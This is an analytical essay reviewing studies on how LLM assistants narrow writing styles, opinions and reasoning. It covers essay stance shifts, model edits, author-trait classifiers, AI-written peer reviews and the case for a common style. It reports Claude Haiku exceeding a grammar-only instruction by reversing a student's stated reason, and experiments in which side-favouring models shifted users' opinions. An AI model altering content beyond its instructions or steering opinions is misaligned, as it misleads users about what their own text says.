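In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They classed 28 of those 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users.

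A language model classified each essay's stance, and it labelled heavy users' essays neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if, hypothetically, 30 in every 100 essays by people who wrote alone were neutral, about 51 in every 100 by heavy users would be.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the assistant, but they chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write. Comparing everyone with access to everyone without it would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as people writing alone, the increase for the whole group with access would be about 34%, roughly half the headline figure.

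Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their real opinions. They may be right, but the questionnaires they describe covered attitudes to language models, creativity and writing preferences, not money and happiness. Some participants may really have thought that it depends. Developers also train assistants to stay neutral on contested political questions, and this experiment can't show whether the neutrality came from that training or from a more general habit.

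The kinds of argument changed too. People who wrote alone drew more on personal experience, while heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion and contained about half as many pronouns. This is the clearest sign of crowding out. If someone thinks money matters because she remembers her parents' debts, a survey of incomes can't replace that reason, even if the survey supports the same conclusion.

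Heavy users noticed some of this. They rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

### Does editing preserve meaning?

An assistant might do less harm if it only edits what someone has already written. To test this, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

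The study turned every draft into an embedding and plotted how revision moved it. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and all went in roughly the same direction, into a region that contained no student essays. The shift was smaller but still present when the models were told to make minimal edits.

In one example, a student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their perks did not outweigh their cons. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the sentence no longer made sense.

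Abdulhai and colleagues describe the edited essays as more supportive of self-driving cars, so the common direction this time wasn't towards neutrality. They give examples of this rather than a count of changed positions. Some of the movement in the plots could also be a change of tone, because all the essays were on the same topic and the models made them all more formal.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion about meaning in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. Their study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. In one part, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts. The variance in writing complexity usually fell, with statistically significant drops of 21% to 50%, but it rose when Llama corrected the abstracts' grammar.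 Of all the rewritten texts in the study, 87% had a similarity to the original above 0.95.

These two results can both be right. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between two embeddings. If every essay's embedding turned 18 degrees in the same direction, each would still be very close to its original, but the whole collection would have moved. An embedding can also change little when a comparison is reversed, as with the sentence about perks and cons, which keeps nearly all its words. The studies used different models, texts and embeddings, and those differences may explain part of the disagreement.

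Sourati and colleagues also looked for convergence in published texts. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in writing complexity fell in Reddit stories, local news and scientific abstracts. The share of text that a detector classified as AI-written predicted later changes in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. The abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT, and did so faster afterwards. Other changes over the same years could have contributed, so the rewriting experiment is better evidence that models cause convergence.

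### Whose voice does the edited text resemble?

Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess these traits from original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. A standard accuracy score fell by about six points on average, and for political party it fell from 0.664 to 0.591, compared with 0.490 for guessing.

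The mistakes were systematic. After rewriting, the classifiers more often labelled writers as older, male and less empathic, and Republicans as Democrats. A Republican who has an assistant polish a speech could therefore sound a little more like a Democrat, even if the policies in it stay the same.

This finding concerns a classifier's predictions, and a classifier trained on unpolished writing may misclassify polished writing. Training a new one on the rewritten texts would show how much information about the author remained. Sourati and colleagues also report that rewriting erased several known links between word use and personality, but some of these links hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, went from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to lose statistical significance.

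Even so, the direction of the mistakes matters more for pluralism than the loss of accuracy does. People might gain some privacy if everyone's writing became equally hard to place, but if it all came to resemble one group's writing, only members of that group would still sound like themselves.

### From writing to thinking

Changes in text don't establish that people adopt a model's way of thinking, since a person can send a polished email and go on thinking as before. In their opinion article, Sourati and colleagues argue that the effect does extend to thought. They cite experiments in which people wrote with a model that researchers had set up to favour one side. The participants' writing moved towards that side, and so did their opinions in a later survey. This is good evidence that a co-writer can influence opinions, but developers usually try to keep ordinary assistants from taking sides.

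They also cite experiments in which people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas produced more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas were more similar from person to person. The less creative writers benefited most. The tool can therefore help each person while narrowing the group's range of ideas.

The article argues that the narrowing matters because groups benefit from varied reasoning. It cites research in which groups of people who approached problems differently outperformed groups of the most able individuals. If everyone learns to solve problems by writing out explicit steps, a group may lose the people who would have used an analogy or noticed an exception. In one test, GPT-4o had to learn to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule and a few of which broke it. Step-by-step reasoning made the model four times slower to learn the correct labels because it kept applying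 the rule to the exceptions.

That test shows a weakness in step-by-step reasoning, but it doesn't show that people copy it. The studies of co-writing and brainstorming measured opinions and ideas, not styles of reasoning. A more direct test would randomly assign some people to use an assistant for several months and others to go without, then have both groups work unaided on word triads, dilemmas and problems with exceptions. If the people who had used the assistant divided problems into parts more often, they would have picked up a way of thinking from it.

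Some evidence already hints that assistants can change the standards behind professional judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detector attributed to a model. The human reviews were 32% more likely to mention clarity as a strength, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. The AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13.

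Reproducibility is a good standard, and some human reviewers probably neglect it. But reviewers usually disagree about what matters in research, and a conference benefits from that disagreement. If most of them submitted reviews written by similar models, authors would start writing to meet the models' criteria, even if no reviewer had changed their mind about what matters.

### When a common style helps

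People who disagree need a way to follow each other's arguments. An orderly answer that separates facts from competing aims may help a hunter and an animal-rights campaigner see where they disagree. Sorensen and colleagues mention a DeepMind model trained to write consensus statements, which people preferred to statements written by individuals. Sourati and colleagues accept that too much diversity makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak nonstandard dialects.

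This defence works well for a committee's briefing paper or a summary of a public consultation, where readers need to compare positions, but less well for the submissions to the consultation. If an assistant has turned every villager's letter into the same balanced list, the summary will be easy to write, but the council won't know how strongly anyone felt or why.

Some of the lost variety is also error. Madur gave models groups of scenarios that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdict changed within three of the ten groups without thinking, and within one with thinking. If those details should make no difference, the loss of variety is an improvement, although ten groups are too few to establish the size of the effect. The same defence of narrowing applies to arithmetic and matters of fact, but not to disputes such as fox hunting, where two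 people can know all the same facts and still disagree.

Users also have aims of their own. In the essay experiment, 12 of the 55 people with access to the model refused to let it write any of their essay, and the light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote alone. Someone who already has a view and uses an assistant to look things up seems to be at little risk. This defence is weaker for heavy users, who are satisfied with their essays and so have little reason to change how they work. It is weakest for people who ask only for a grammar check, because they have tried to keep control of the content and may not reread a sentence they thought was finished.
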